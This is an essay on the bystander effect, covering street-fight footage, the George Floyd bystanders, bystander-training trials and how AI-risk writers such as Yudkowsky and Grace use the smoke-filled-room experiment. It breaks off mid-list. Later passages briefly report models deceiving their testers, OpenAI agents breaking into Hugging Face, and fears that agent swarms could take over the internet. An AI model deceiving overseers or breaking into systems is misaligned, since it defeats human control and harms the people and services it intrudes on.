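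The incidents are also a selected set. Discover Society's *The Helpful Bystander* (2019) points out that police files leave out conflicts that bystanders ended before anybody called the police, so studies based on them probably underestimate how often people help. Live recording reduces that problem, but an operator has to notice the trouble first, so a quarrel that a friend ends in five seconds may never be recorded. The cameras mostly cover streets full of bars, where many bystanders have been drinking, and they can't show attacks indoors, such as the one in a hallway that killed Kitty Genovese. Coding requirements narrow the set further. Pighini, Norscia and colleagues (2026), in *Affiliation as a Social Tension Buffer in the Aftermath of Street Fights*, began with 2,888 recorded incidents in Amsterdam and could use 30.

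It's hard to say which way all this biases the rate of helping. The bigger obstacle to applying that rate to other situations is that a street fight is easy to recognize. Bystanders don't need to study each other's faces to tell whether something is wrong, and they can see when somebody else steps in.

Even among filmed conflicts, clearer danger seems to bring more help. Lindegaard, Liebst and colleagues (2022), in *Does Danger Level Affect Bystander Intervention in Real-Life Conflicts?*, found that bystanders in 80 conflicts were 19 times more likely to intervene when there was danger. (A later review by Levine, who worked on that study, describes its result as no relationship between the two.)

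A waiting room where nobody gets up doesn't contradict a street where somebody nearly always steps in. The waiting room had three people, an ambiguous sign of danger and nobody reacting, while the street has sixteen people, an obvious conflict and often a friend or two of the people fighting. Even if each person on the street is less likely to act than he would be alone, the victim will usually get help.

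Levine goes further and argues that camera research shows "conclusively" that getting bystanders to intervene is not the main problem in serious emergencies, and that making their intervention succeed is harder. That is a fair reading for public fights but too strong for emergencies in general, because a danger that nobody has recognized doesn't produce footage of people failing to respond to it. But he is right that we can't learn much about whether interventions work by counting them.

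### The killing of George Floyd

On May 25, 2020, the Minneapolis police officer Derek Chauvin murdered George Floyd by kneeling on his neck for more than nine minutes. Three other officers were present, and a group of strangers watched from the sidewalk. For *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd*, Levine, Walton and colleagues (2025) synchronized 12 videos from phones, street cameras and the officers' body cameras, and transcribed what everyone said.

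In 11 minutes and 49 seconds, the bystanders made 205 remarks aimed at changing what was happening. They addressed 177 of these to the police. One man, Donald Williams, made 106 of them. The bystanders told the officers that Floyd's nose was bleeding, that he couldn't breathe and that he wasn't responding. They asked whether he had a pulse, and they ordered Chauvin to get off him. Several filmed. None of the bystanders knew Floyd or each other.

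None of the bystanders tried to pull Chauvin away. When Williams stepped off the sidewalk, one officer moved toward him and Chauvin took out his pepper spray. Bystanders stepped into the road seven more times, and that officer usually sent them back. Intervening physically was harder than in an ordinary street fight, where a few people can hold an aggressor's arms, because Chauvin had a gun, three armed colleagues and apparent legal authority.

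Levine and colleagues identify five moments when the bystanders may have influenced the officers. Each time, an officer named Thomas Lane raised a concern with his colleagues soon after a bystander had voiced a similar one. For example, after an off-duty firefighter told the officers to check for a pulse, Lane asked whether they had found one. The others ignored him or dismissed his concerns, and he never pressed a point a second time.

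Four of the five moments followed bystanders' assessments of Floyd's condition or of how the police were treating him, and the fifth followed a command. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that assessments work better on powerful people because they don't openly challenge those people's authority. Assessments made up only about a quarter of the remarks to the police, so four out of five is more than one would expect by chance. But five moments in a single case are weak evidence, and Lane might have spoken up even if the sidewalk had been empty, because he was beside Floyd and could see that something was wrong.

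The case is stronger evidence that a disaster can happen even when people try to stop it. These bystanders noticed what was happening, understood it, felt responsible and acted for almost twelve minutes. They failed because only the police officers could safely have ended the restraint, and the officers would not listen.

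## Whether training makes bystanders act

The people who pleaded with Derek Chauvin didn't need training to speak up. But many bystanders hold back, and an obvious remedy is to teach them why they do.

### Learning about the bystander effect

In 1978 Beaman and colleagues tested whether training makes bystanders act. InThinking's *Beaman et al (1978)*, a revision page for schools, summarizes the experiment, which divided 80 psychology students into four groups of 20. The first group watched a 50-minute film that explained Latané and Darley's model of helping and re-enacted the classic experiments. The second heard a lecture with the same content but no re-enactments, the third heard a lecture about obesity, and the fourth had no lesson.

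Two weeks later, each student arrived with a female confederate for what seemed to be an unrelated study of communication. A man was lying on the floor of the room they had been sent to, and the confederate ignored him. Students counted as helping if they went to him, called out to him, told the confederate they should get help, or reported him to the experimenter.

The film and the lecture worked about equally well. Of the 40 students who had learned about bystanders, 17 (42.5 percent) helped, compared with 10 of the 40 others (25 percent). This result is encouraging but weak. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.16, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall in helping of 3 percentage points to a rise of 38. The experimenters would have needed roughly 220 students to have a good chance of detecting a true difference of 17.5 points.

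No student came across the man alone, so the experiment can't show whether the lesson made a passive companion less influential or just made students more helpful in general. The test also closely resembled the experiments students had recently learned about, with a staged emergency and a silent companion in a psychology study. The experimenters excluded three people who suspected a connection, but others may have suspected one without saying so. Even so, 23 of the 40 students who had learned why bystanders fail to act did not help the man.

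### What the programs teach

Modern programs do more than explain the bystander effect, and many aim to prevent sexual assault. A 2013 law requires American colleges in federal student aid programs to include bystander intervention in their training for new students. Kettrey, Marx and Tanner-Smith (2019), in *Effects of bystander programs on the prevention of sexual assault among adolescents*, describe how such programs work through a version of Latané and Darley's steps.

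Students learn to notice and interpret an event by studying warning signs, such as someone leading a drunk person to an isolated room, and what counts as assault. To encourage responsibility, the programs treat students as possible allies instead of possible attackers or victims, which also makes them less defensive. For the last two steps, students learn what they could say or do.

The Green Dot training program teaches three options: confront the person directly, distract someone, or delegate the job to somebody else. Over 100 colleges have used it, according to *Bystander Programs*, an article critical of this kind of training. Distracting and delegating should help with audience inhibition. A student who asks a drunk friend to come and find her coat hasn't accused anybody, and won't look foolish if nothing was wrong.

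### Attitudes and reported action

Kettrey and colleagues pooled results from studies of school and college programs. Most of the studies assigned students at random. The table gives the average effects as Hedges' g. A positive number means trained students did better than untrained ones, and "n.s." means the difference was not statistically significant.

| Outcome | Within two weeks | 1 to 4 months | 6 to 12 months |
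|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing an assault or its warning signs | 0.19 (n.s.) | 0.04 (n.s.) | −0.06 (n.s., one study) |
| Seeing that a situation calls for action | 0.57 | 0.39 | 1.56 (one study) |
| Taking responsibility | 0.29 (n.s.) | 0.32 | – |
| Knowing what to do | 0.54 (n.s.) | 0.63 (one study) | – |
| Confidence | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.13 (n.s., one study) |
| Intending to step in | 0.17 (n.s.) | 0.41 | 0.23 |
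| Stepping in, by their own account | – | 0.27 | 0.12 (n.s.) |

All of these results come from students' own reports. The first six rows cover what students thought or felt able to do, and only the last covers what they said they did. If half of untrained students would step in, an effect of 0.27 would raise the share to about 62 percent among trained students. An effect of that size would offset most of the average bystander effect of −0.35, if self-reports were as accurate as direct observation.

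The questionnaire results may overstate how much training makes bystanders act. The questionnaire asks about acts such as walking home a friend who has had too much to drink. In one study, students averaged 28 points out of 49 for the month before training, and Kettrey and colleagues calculate that the pooled effect would add about five more acts a month. If each point is an act, those students were already intervening almost every day, so the scale must count a lot of ordinary kindness. Trained students have also just learned which answers sound good. In most of the randomized trials, the researchers had developed the program or had close ties to its developers.

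Some of the changes over time may be noise. The effects on responsibility and knowing what to do became statistically significant only after a month or more, and Kettrey and colleagues suggest that students may need time to reflect. But the estimates rose only slightly, from 0.29 to 0.32 for responsibility and from 0.54 to 0.63 for knowing what to do, so the early ones may have been less precise.

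It is also unclear how fast the effect on action fades. Its 95 percent interval was 0.19 to 0.36 in the first few months and −0.08 to 0.32 later, but the difference between the two estimates could easily be chance (p is about 0.18). There is decent evidence that students report stepping in more for up to four months, but what happens after that is uncertain. Kettrey and colleagues recommend booster sessions, which seem a sensible precaution.

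The weakest results are for noticing, the first step. Only a few studies measured it, partly by asking students whether they would be too busy at a party to spot someone at risk. That is a poor measure, since people can't easily report what they fail to notice. Still, reported action rose without any clear gain in noticing. In *Effects of bystander sexual assault prevention programs on promoting intervention skills*, a later paper on the same kind of program, Kettrey and Marx (2020) conclude that it is uncertain whether people act because their skills improve. Training may work in another way, such as by convincing students that their friends would approve.

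Anti-bullying programs have effects of about the same size. In *The Effectiveness of Interventions on Bullying and Cyberbullying Bystander*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2024) pooled 49 studies and found an average effect of 0.25 on Cohen's d, which is almost the same measure as Hedges' g. Effects were larger in studies with fewer than 100 participants, in programs shorter than a month and among college students.

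Monash University's research summary, *From passive observers to active supporters*, cites the larger effects in small studies as a reason to teach in smaller groups. But a study with 80 participants could have taught them all together, so the size of a study doesn't show the size of its classes. Publication bias may explain the larger effects in small studies, and short programs may look better because researchers measure the results sooner, so neither pattern is a good guide to designing a program.

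### Practicing with a chatbot

People may avoid practicing what to say as bystanders because they fear getting it wrong in front of others. Bae, Trenfield and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Bystander Intervention Through Conversational AI*, tried to remove that fear by having students practice with a chatbot built on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The chatbot described incidents such as racist remarks or bullying, asked students how they would respond and gave them feedback. Other students kept a journal about bystander intervention or had no task between surveys.

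The first experiment started with 91 students at one college, but only 16 completed the final survey, five of whom had trained with the chatbot. The second recruited 120 students online and cut the training to two ten-minute sessions. By the next survey, the trained students' confidence had risen about 13 points more on a 100-point scale than that of students who did nothing (p = 0.013), but not significantly more than that of students who kept a journal.

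Even the 13-point result is doubtful, because it doesn't match the averages Bae and colleagues list for confidence after training: 69.1 for the chatbot group, 69.5 for the group that did nothing and 57.6 for the journal group. The last two figures may have been swapped, but as printed they show no advantage for the chatbot over doing nothing.

Training made no significant difference to what students said they had done. Before training, the trained students in the second experiment reported stepping in for 77 percent of the kinds of situation they had encountered. A month after training, the figure was 76 percent. Just 29 trained students remained by then, so the experiment could have missed a real improvement. For now, the chatbot is an inexpensive way to practice that may make people feel more confident.

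### Whether fewer people get hurt

A bystander's confidence helps a victim only if it leads the bystander to help. The best evidence on harm comes from a trial of Green Dot in 26 Kentucky high schools, half of them randomly assigned to the program. For *RCT Testing Bystander Effectiveness to Reduce Violence*, Coker, Bush and colleagues (2017) collected 89,707 anonymous surveys over five years, starting before the program began.

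Staff from rape crisis centers gave a 50-minute speech at each Green Dot school every year. They also invited students whom others respected or imitated to a five-hour training session, hoping that these students' friends would pick up the habit of stepping in. By the fourth year, about 13 percent of students had taken the longer training.

These are the shares of students who said that they had committed or suffered sexual violence in the past year, which here means sex through pressure, force, alcohol or drugs:

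| | Committed: Green Dot | Committed: other schools | Suffered: Green Dot | Suffered: other schools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the program | 7.0% | 7.3% | 17.3% | 18.3% |
| Year 1 | 7.4% | 6.6% | 17.4% | 16.5% |
| Year 2 | 7.2% | 7.7% | 16.4% | 17.9% |
| Year 3 | 5.3% | 6.3% | 13.4% | 15.4% |
| Year 4 | 5.0% | 6.3% | 13.2% | 14.9% |

Green Dot had no clear benefit in the first two years. In the third and fourth years, students in Green Dot schools were 17 and 21 percent less likely to report committing sexual violence, and 12 to 13 percent less likely to report suffering it. In the third year, that meant about 20 fewer victims per 1,000 students.

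The speeches might have made students less willing to admit to violence, but that would not explain why fewer of them reported being victims. If anything, the training should have made them quicker to recognize violence against them. The victim reports make the trial more convincing than studies that ask only about helping. However, the share of students who completed the survey fell from 93 to 77 percent over the five years, and Coker and colleagues could not follow individuals because the surveys were anonymous.

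Kettrey and colleagues found no significant effect on how many students committed sexual assault, but their result is consistent with the Kentucky findings. Their estimate after six months to a year was 0.10 in the helpful direction, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.30. Converted to the same scale, the Kentucky reductions are about 0.11 and 0.14, well within that interval. A benefit that small is hard to detect in a modest-sized study, but it could still spare many people from assault.

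In a later review, *Effects of Campus Sexual Assault Prevention Programs on Attitudes and Behaviors*, Kettrey, Thompson and colleagues (2023) also describe the effect of college programs on violence as limited. They recommend looking beyond individuals to their relationships and communities, which is roughly what Green Dot tried to do by training popular students.

Assaults could have fallen without bystanders preventing them, because the speeches also reached students who might have committed violence and may have changed some of their minds about it. *Bystander Intervention Efficacy to Reduce Teen Dating Violence Among High School Youth*, which uses data from the same trial, cites an earlier analysis that attributed the fall in sexual violence both to students becoming less accepting of violence and to their intervening more.

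### Familiar emergencies and new ones

The Kentucky trial is good evidence that inaction is not a fixed part of human nature, because if it were, neither an hour's lecture nor four years of speeches should change it. The studies of reported action add a little support. There is much less evidence from watching people in staged emergencies, and it comes mainly from Beaman's 80 students and the first-aid films that made students less influenced by other people's presence when they heard someone choking.

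Teaching a skill may not be enough to make bystanders act if the lesson leaves out how other people influence them. Kono, Takaishi and colleagues (2024), in *Bystanders' willingness to assist using automated external defibrillators during cardiac arrest*, asked 1,088 people in Japan to imagine someone's heart stopping at a train station. On a quiet platform, 84 percent said they would run and call for help, compared with 71 percent on a crowded one. Willingness was lower on the crowded platform whether or not people had taken a defibrillator course. This is only weak evidence, because the emergency was imaginary and more than half of the trained people had taken their course over five years earlier.

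All of this training prepares people for events that happen often. Instructors know the warning signs of an assault because many assaults have already happened, and they can recommend a response that one or two people can carry out on the spot. A student who has rehearsed that response has already done most of steps two and four, recognizing an emergency and deciding how to help, before one occurs.

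For a danger that has never occurred, an instructor cannot teach people which signs should worry them or what to do next. The instructor could still teach them to say that they are worried and not to read too much into other people's calm, which might help with a new technology as much as with a collapsed stranger. None of these trials tested whether such general lessons carry over to a new kind of danger. A researcher could find out by giving students Beaman's lecture and then, instead of having them come across a collapsed stranger, putting them in a meeting where everyone else ignores an alarming figure in a safety report.

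## How AI risk writing uses the experiment

The best-known application of the smoke-filled room experiment to AI is *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky argued against people who wanted to wait until AGI was visibly near before working on *alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

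Yudkowsky had first written about the experiment in *Bystander Apathy*, a 2009 blog post that doesn't discuss AI. He named diffusion of responsibility and pluralistic ignorance as the main causes of inaction, and added that nervousness about acting in public might play a role. One reader replied that people might be taking global warming and the economic crisis lightly because everyone else was acting normally. By 2017 Yudkowsky was making a similar argument about AI, and embarrassment had become central to it.

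### The argument for not waiting

The essay is long and conversational, but its main argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People who see an ambiguous sign of danger in company hold back because they are afraid of looking foolish. They mistake this fear for doubt about whether the danger is real.
2. A fire alarm makes it socially safe to react. It creates *common knowledge*: everyone knows about the alarm, knows that everyone else knows, and so on.
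3. Signs of AGI will always be arguable, so nothing short of AGI itself will create such common knowledge.
4. People who wait for a clear sign will therefore go on feeling uncertain until it is too late to do much.
5. So they should start work now, despite the feeling.

Yudkowsky supports the first two premises with a puzzle. Smoke from under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, since most alarms are false. Yet people leave readily when they hear an alarm and hesitate when they see smoke. If they hesitated because they doubted there was a fire, they should hesitate more at the alarm. He concludes that they hesitate because they worry about what other people think.

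He supports the third premise with examples from history. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. People can also explain milestones away. Some had thought that a computer would need something like general intelligence to become world chess champion, but when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, they learned partly that chess was easier than it looked.

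Only the first premise depends on the smoke study. The second is about alarms, and the Columbia experiment had no alarm. The third is about how technology develops. Yudkowsky also has an argument for starting early that does not depend on this psychology. He takes it from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argued that if we knew aliens would land in thirty years, we would start preparing now. The argument depends on how long the preparations take, and it would apply equally to someone living alone.

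Yudkowsky uses the smoke study as a reason to discount other people's doubts about AGI, but the study offers limited support for this. It shows that the presence of others changes how people respond on average, but someone who says the evidence for AGI is weak may have looked at it and found it weak.

Yudkowsky proposes a test for readers who think there is a 50 percent chance of AGI within some number of years and find this too uncertain to act on. He asks them to imagine that everyone else on Earth gives the same estimate and agrees on what to do about it. If acting then feels quite different, he argues, their hesitation wasn't really about the date. He may be right, but the reason needn't have been embarrassment. Other people's agreement is some evidence that the plan is good. If the plan needs many people, as lifting a car does, their agreement also makes each person's effort less likely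 to be wasted.

Yudkowsky concludes, "So there isn't going to be a fire alarm. Period." His historical examples are good evidence against counting on a clear warning, but weaker evidence that there will never be one, because he chose cases in which experts were badly wrong. He grants that people also said "fifty years" when it did turn out to be fifty years.

### Yudkowsky's account and the 1968 paper

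The essay gives the right figures for all three conditions. Two other details are wrong, though neither matters. Yudkowsky describes the tests of lone students and of students sitting with actors as "subsequent manipulations", but they come from the same paper, and in the 2009 post the smoke comes from under the door instead of a vent.

Two other claims in the 2009 post are less accurate. Yudkowsky wrote that as a group grows, each member becomes less likely to act, and so does the group as a whole. The smoke study suggests this too, but Stalder's reanalysis found that victims were more likely to get help when there were more bystanders, if those bystanders were cut off from each other. Yudkowsky also thought that telling people about the bystander effect seemed to reduce it strongly, but Beaman's experiment with 80 students only weakly supports this.

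In the 2017 essay he says he has read a number of replications and variations, and that "the effect size is blatant". This is fair for the smoke study but too strong for the research as a whole, because the pooled average effect, published six years before the essay, is far smaller. He was right, though, not to expect the replication crisis to overturn the bystander effect.

The bigger discrepancy is over why the students stayed in the room. According to Yudkowsky, the experiments seemed to show that the cause was pluralistic ignorance, with everyone trying not to look panicky. Latané and Darley preferred a different explanation, in which the students weren't hiding any fear because each other's calm had convinced them there was no fire. Yudkowsky says that embarrassment explains why lone students usually reacted, but a lone student also has no calm companions to reassure him, so both explanations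 predict that result.

Yudkowsky's reading is still reasonable, since Latané and Darley themselves soon gave embarrassment a larger role in their explanation, but he presents an open question as nearly settled.

It matters whether people are mistaken or hiding their fear, because the two problems need different remedies. Suppose someone in the smoky room had passed around a secret ballot asking whether this might be a fire. If all three students were hiding their worry, all three would vote yes and they could leave together. If they sincerely thought it was steam, all three would vote no and the result would make them even more confident. Those students would need better evidence, or a chance to form their own opinions before seeing how the others reacted.

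If people are privately worried about AI, an anonymous survey or a respectable excuse to speak may be enough to get them talking. But if other people's calm has convinced them there is nothing to worry about, permission to be afraid won't help much.

### Grace's reply

Grace agrees with about half of Yudkowsky's essay but disputes its account of alarms, noting that people often ignore them. In one filmed test, people who heard an alarm stayed where they were and waited for instructions, then moved quickly once someone in a vest told them to. Grace also collected tweets from people who were ignoring alarms. The tweets are poor evidence of how common this is, because people who leave a building have little reason to tweet about it, but they show that an alarm doesn't reliably make leaving feel normal.

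Grace suspects that when alarms work, it is often by waking people who are asleep. They may also work by being unbearably loud, by having the authority of a school or fire brigade behind them, or by giving a cautious person something to point to besides their own sense that there is smoke. This last effect can happen by degrees. For example, it is easier to say "have you seen GPT-3 though?" than to say that AI seems scary. In the LessWrong discussion of Grace's essay, *Beyond fire alarms*, a reader's summary also notes that most of these mechanisms can work partially or incrementally. If so, people don't need a single moment at which everyone agrees.

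This weakens Yudkowsky's second premise and the puzzle behind the first. People may leave when an alarm sounds because of drills, noise and rules. If so, we can learn little from their leaving about why they hesitate when they see smoke.

Grace's main objection is that company slows people's response to a danger without stopping it. In ordinary life, somebody asks whether anyone else can smell something, a second person sniffs and says it might be smoke, and a third gets up to look. Concern can also fade through such exchanges. Grace was once in a city square with colleagues when they heard a very loud bang. The colleagues remarked on it, joked about it and changed the subject, while Grace kept worrying and discreetly looked it up on a phone.

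Concern about larger dangers seems to build in the same way. A few scientists worried about experiments with recombinant DNA, and their concern spread despite opposition and led to the Asilomar conference. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong support for the idea that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, and bans followed. Smaller groups must have been worried enough to investigate before then. Grace knows of no single alarm in either case. Both accounts are rough, and Grace based the ozone one on a brief look at Wikipedia, but they are counterexamples to the idea that societies don't act until the evidence is beyond dispute.

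Grace thinks that people who speak early matter a great deal, because each person who leaves makes leaving less embarrassing for the next. Suppose there are ten people in a room. One will leave unprompted, another will leave once one person has gone, another once two have gone, and so on up to nine. All ten end up outside. But if the second person waits for two people to leave instead of one, the first person walks out and nobody follows. One more person willing to go first would then empty the room. Two groups with almost the same level of private worry can therefore behave completely differently. This is encouraging for anyone thinking of speaking up, but it also means that concern won't necessarily build by itself.

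Grace also thinks people put too much weight on the case of the student who sat with two calm actors. Someone surrounded by actors who claimed to have thought about AGI and found it harmless probably wouldn't make it a priority either, "which seems fine". The 10 percent figure is therefore weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's argument than the results from groups of three naive participants.

Finally, Grace doubts that fear of looking afraid is the right description. It can feel just as hard to wear a cape in public, correct a professor's equation or be the first to dance. Perhaps people dislike standing out, or starting a conflict, or making a bid for leadership that others may ignore. (Yudkowsky had floated something close to the last of these in 2009, when he wrote that being first to act might look like a dangerous bid for status.)

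A general reluctance to stand out would not always favor calm, because in an alarmed group the relaxed person would keep quiet. Grace points out that plenty of people voice fears loudly and on little evidence, because they care mostly about what their own side thinks. In a poll of Grace's Twitter readers, a sizable minority said they felt pressure to be cautious more often than pressure to be incautious. Grace guesses that the pressure against showing fear is somewhat stronger overall. That is a much weaker bias than Yudkowsky's first premise describes, and its strength probably depends on who someone spends time with.

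### Grace's remedies and Yudkowsky's possible answers

Grace advises people to ask whether they would be embarrassed to express deep concern about AI among their friends and colleagues, and to adjust their views if so. She advises against leaping into action merely because no alarm is coming. She also suggests that people make things easier for others by voicing awkward worries and responding to those of others with curiosity instead of laughter.

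Other proposals change the setting. Five hundred people might respond to an alarm better in a hundred rooms of five than in one auditorium, because some of the small groups would leave and the rest might see them go. An organizer could have people discuss a worrying question in pairs before raising it with everyone. People could also use evidence that doesn't depend on how nervous they feel, such as expert surveys. In one that Grace helped run, the median machine learning expert put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI, such as human extinction, at about 5 percent.

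Grace also suggests writing rules in advance, since an official can draft an evacuation policy without looking frightened. An AI company could appoint the equivalent of a fire warden, with authority to halt a project if a safety analysis warranted it. If alarms are important, people can build them by choosing measurable benchmarks, getting authorities to agree on the precautions each one should trigger, and publishing how close AI systems are to the benchmarks.

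Grace offers these as ideas that might work, and the experiments support some of them only indirectly. In Bickman's telepathy experiment, for instance, people went for help faster after another listener cried out in alarm. The prearranged benchmark looks the most promising, because it could help whichever explanation of the smoke study is right. It gives people who are secretly worried an excuse to act, and it commits people to a response before others' calm can reassure them. But people still have to follow the rule once the benchmark is reached, and by then they may have found reasons to think the benchmark was badly chosen.

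Yudkowsky could answer that a slower response is enough only if the danger is slow too. Concern about the ozone layer could build through years of argument and still lead to useful action. In 1986, the night before the space shuttle Challenger launched, engineers warned that cold weather might make its rocket seals fail. Their concern didn't spread far enough by morning, and seven people died. AGI might turn out more like Challenger, especially if only people inside the leading project have the clearest evidence. Yudkowsky argues that the date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, so everyone else will tend to think it is further off than it is.

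Grace and Yudkowsky also disagree less than their argument over alarms suggests. Grace takes Yudkowsky to expect that things will look basically the same until AGI arrives, but his essay imagines a flood of striking results that leads even skeptics to say that AGI might be fifteen years away, and later perhaps ten. He expects concern to grow, though he thinks some prominent people will still be disputing the danger at the end. Grace admits in a footnote to being more worried about AI than most people and to suspecting that the coordinated response will come too late. They now differ mostly on whether concern will build quickly enough, which a six-minute experiment can't settle.

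### Later uses and rival explanations

Later writing on AI risk has tended to repeat Yudkowsky's version of the experiment. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, an online explainer, summarizes his essay as saying that people fail to react to smoke for fear of looking foolish, and tell themselves that the evidence is too weak. It also distinguishes a fire alarm, which concerns how capable AI has become, from a *warning shot*, in which an AI system misbehaves or does damage. *Bystander Apathy* is also linked in an April 2023 post on why machine learning researchers disagree about existential risk.

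Schubert (2022) notes in *On bystander effects regarding AI risk* that people have cited the bystander effect to explain why there isn't more investment in reducing the danger. The cause could be diffusion of responsibility, since someone might be convinced of the danger and still leave the funding to others. The smoke study is poor support for that claim, because Latané and Darley used it to argue that diffusion did not cause the inaction they observed. The seizure experiment would be better evidence.

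Yudkowsky has since made much the same case without using the experiment. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose online supplement includes *The Lemoine Effect*. They named the effect after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. In their account, the most easily alarmed person raises every alarm about AI too early, and others rightly dismiss it. After that, nobody can easily raise it again, even when the technology has improved enough to justify it.

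This directly challenges Grace's hopes for people who speak early. In the room of ten, a person who runs out shouting and turns out to be wrong could make everyone else slower to leave next time. The worry is plausible, but Yudkowsky and Soares claim that this happens with all alarms over AI, and their evidence is one striking case and a handful of small incidents. They add that the world has done nothing in response to those incidents, which include models deceiving their testers. But they describe the systems involved as weak and incapable of major danger, so the muted reaction is poor evidence of how people would react to a dangerous system.

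The Lemoine effect doesn't require bystanders, either. Someone living alone will learn to ignore a smoke detector that goes off whenever they make toast.

Several other explanations also leave out bystanders. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) examines why high-profile warnings about extinction have not mobilized the public. One reason it gives is that people avoid reminders of death. *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, a page by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, describes the subject as awkward to raise in conversation and difficult to accept, grasp or respond to. Only the awkwardness clearly involves other people. *AI risk and the rational voter* challenges the common belief that people would recognize a real threat from AI and prevent it. It compares public opinion to political loyalties that new facts barely affect, and to parents' refusal of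 vaccines, which carries little risk because everyone else's children have had them.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If people are hiding their worry from each other, they should admit to more of it in a private survey than in a meeting. If they avoid thinking about death, or have little to gain from being right, they should seem just as unconcerned in private. Weak public mobilization fits all of these explanations, so a writer who wants to blame the bystander effect needs to show that people respond differently to the same warning when alone.

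## Signs of imminent AGI compared with the smoke

No experiment appears to have compared how people respond to the same warning about AGI when alone and when in a group. The next best approach is to see where people stop in the five steps to helping. If most people never notice the signs, or explain them away, the smoke-filled room is a good comparison. The seizure experiment and the volunteer's dilemma are better guides if people recognize a danger and still do little.

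### Noticing the signs

Most Americans say they are worried about AI. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026), 73 percent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) puts that majority at 64 percent in an October poll. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys with different wordings, and in all five more people viewed AI negatively than positively. In the Pew survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited, and 9 percent were more excited than concerned.

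Polls like these are a poor test of whether people notice the danger, because the question draws their attention to it. Someone who tells a pollster they are "somewhat concerned" may not have thought about AI all week. The Columbia experimenters watched for when a student first saw the smoke, without having asked him about the vent beforehand.

There is also weak evidence that alarming news doesn't change people's views much. In September, 53 percent of people in the Quinnipiac poll expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. Between the two polls, AI agents made by OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evidence is weak because people could reasonably think that the break-in had little to do with their daily lives.

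The polls are better evidence about pluralistic ignorance, since they work a little like a secret ballot in the waiting room. If 73 percent of people are concerned, a worried person sitting with two random Americans will be the only worried one about 7 percent of the time (0.27^2). So anyone who assumes that two companions are calm because they are silent about AI will usually be wrong about at least one of them. To find out whether people make this mistake, a pollster would have to ask them how worried they think everyone else is.

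### Interpreting the signs

The signs are much harder to interpret. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

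Some forecasts missed by a wide margin. Todd expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasters expected. It had reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

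Calm companions are not an obvious explanation for these forecasters' errors, though the forecasters may sound like the students who took smoke for steam. Todd's explanation is that progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that a benchmark score can double from 10 to 20 percent as easily as from 2 to 4. One unexpected acceleration would make forecasts about mathematics, coding and revenue all too low, so the misses are not independent failures of judgment. Forecasters may also have reassured each other with their caution, but Todd's scoring can't show whether they did.

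Someone who expects a long wait for AGI can accept all of these results. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output, and solving mathematics problems is not the same as doing nearly all intellectual work. In a debate in late November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median estimate for full automation. By contrast, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has called for a pause and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

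Those predictions concern different events, but they suggest very different levels of urgency. The experts argue about them openly, so neither side is mistaking silence for calm. A layperson is in a worse position, like someone in the smoke-filled room who sees one knowledgeable person run for the door and another stay seated.

People can also explain away a specific incident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns against dismissing the Hugging Face break-in because nobody was hurt or because it looks like one company's failure. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. Like the smoke the students saw, the break-in is ambiguous. It could be a minor malfunction or an early sign of a disaster, and the harmless explanation is more comfortable to believe.

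### Who should act, and what they should do

By step three, many of the people closest to the technology are already convinced there is a danger. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI could advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. They did not ask anybody to slow down yet, and they said each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

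Amodei's September essay divides the job into three steps. Anthropic took on the first alone, promising outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The second step is to set common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, which needs the whole industry and some help from governments. The third needs cooperation with authoritarian states. Amodei adds that every leading company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, which is an appeal not to leave the problem to OpenAI.

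Governments have done less than this plan requires. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that legislation in the United States has largely stalled and that President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, though this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent of respondents supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

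All this pointing at other people only partly resembles diffusion of responsibility. The women in the seizure study could leave the job to another listener because she could fetch help just as well, whereas the companies argue that none of them can do the whole job alone. That belief is convenient for them, but it isn't just an excuse, since rivals who agree to slow down may run into legal trouble.

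People who want to act also disagree about what to do:
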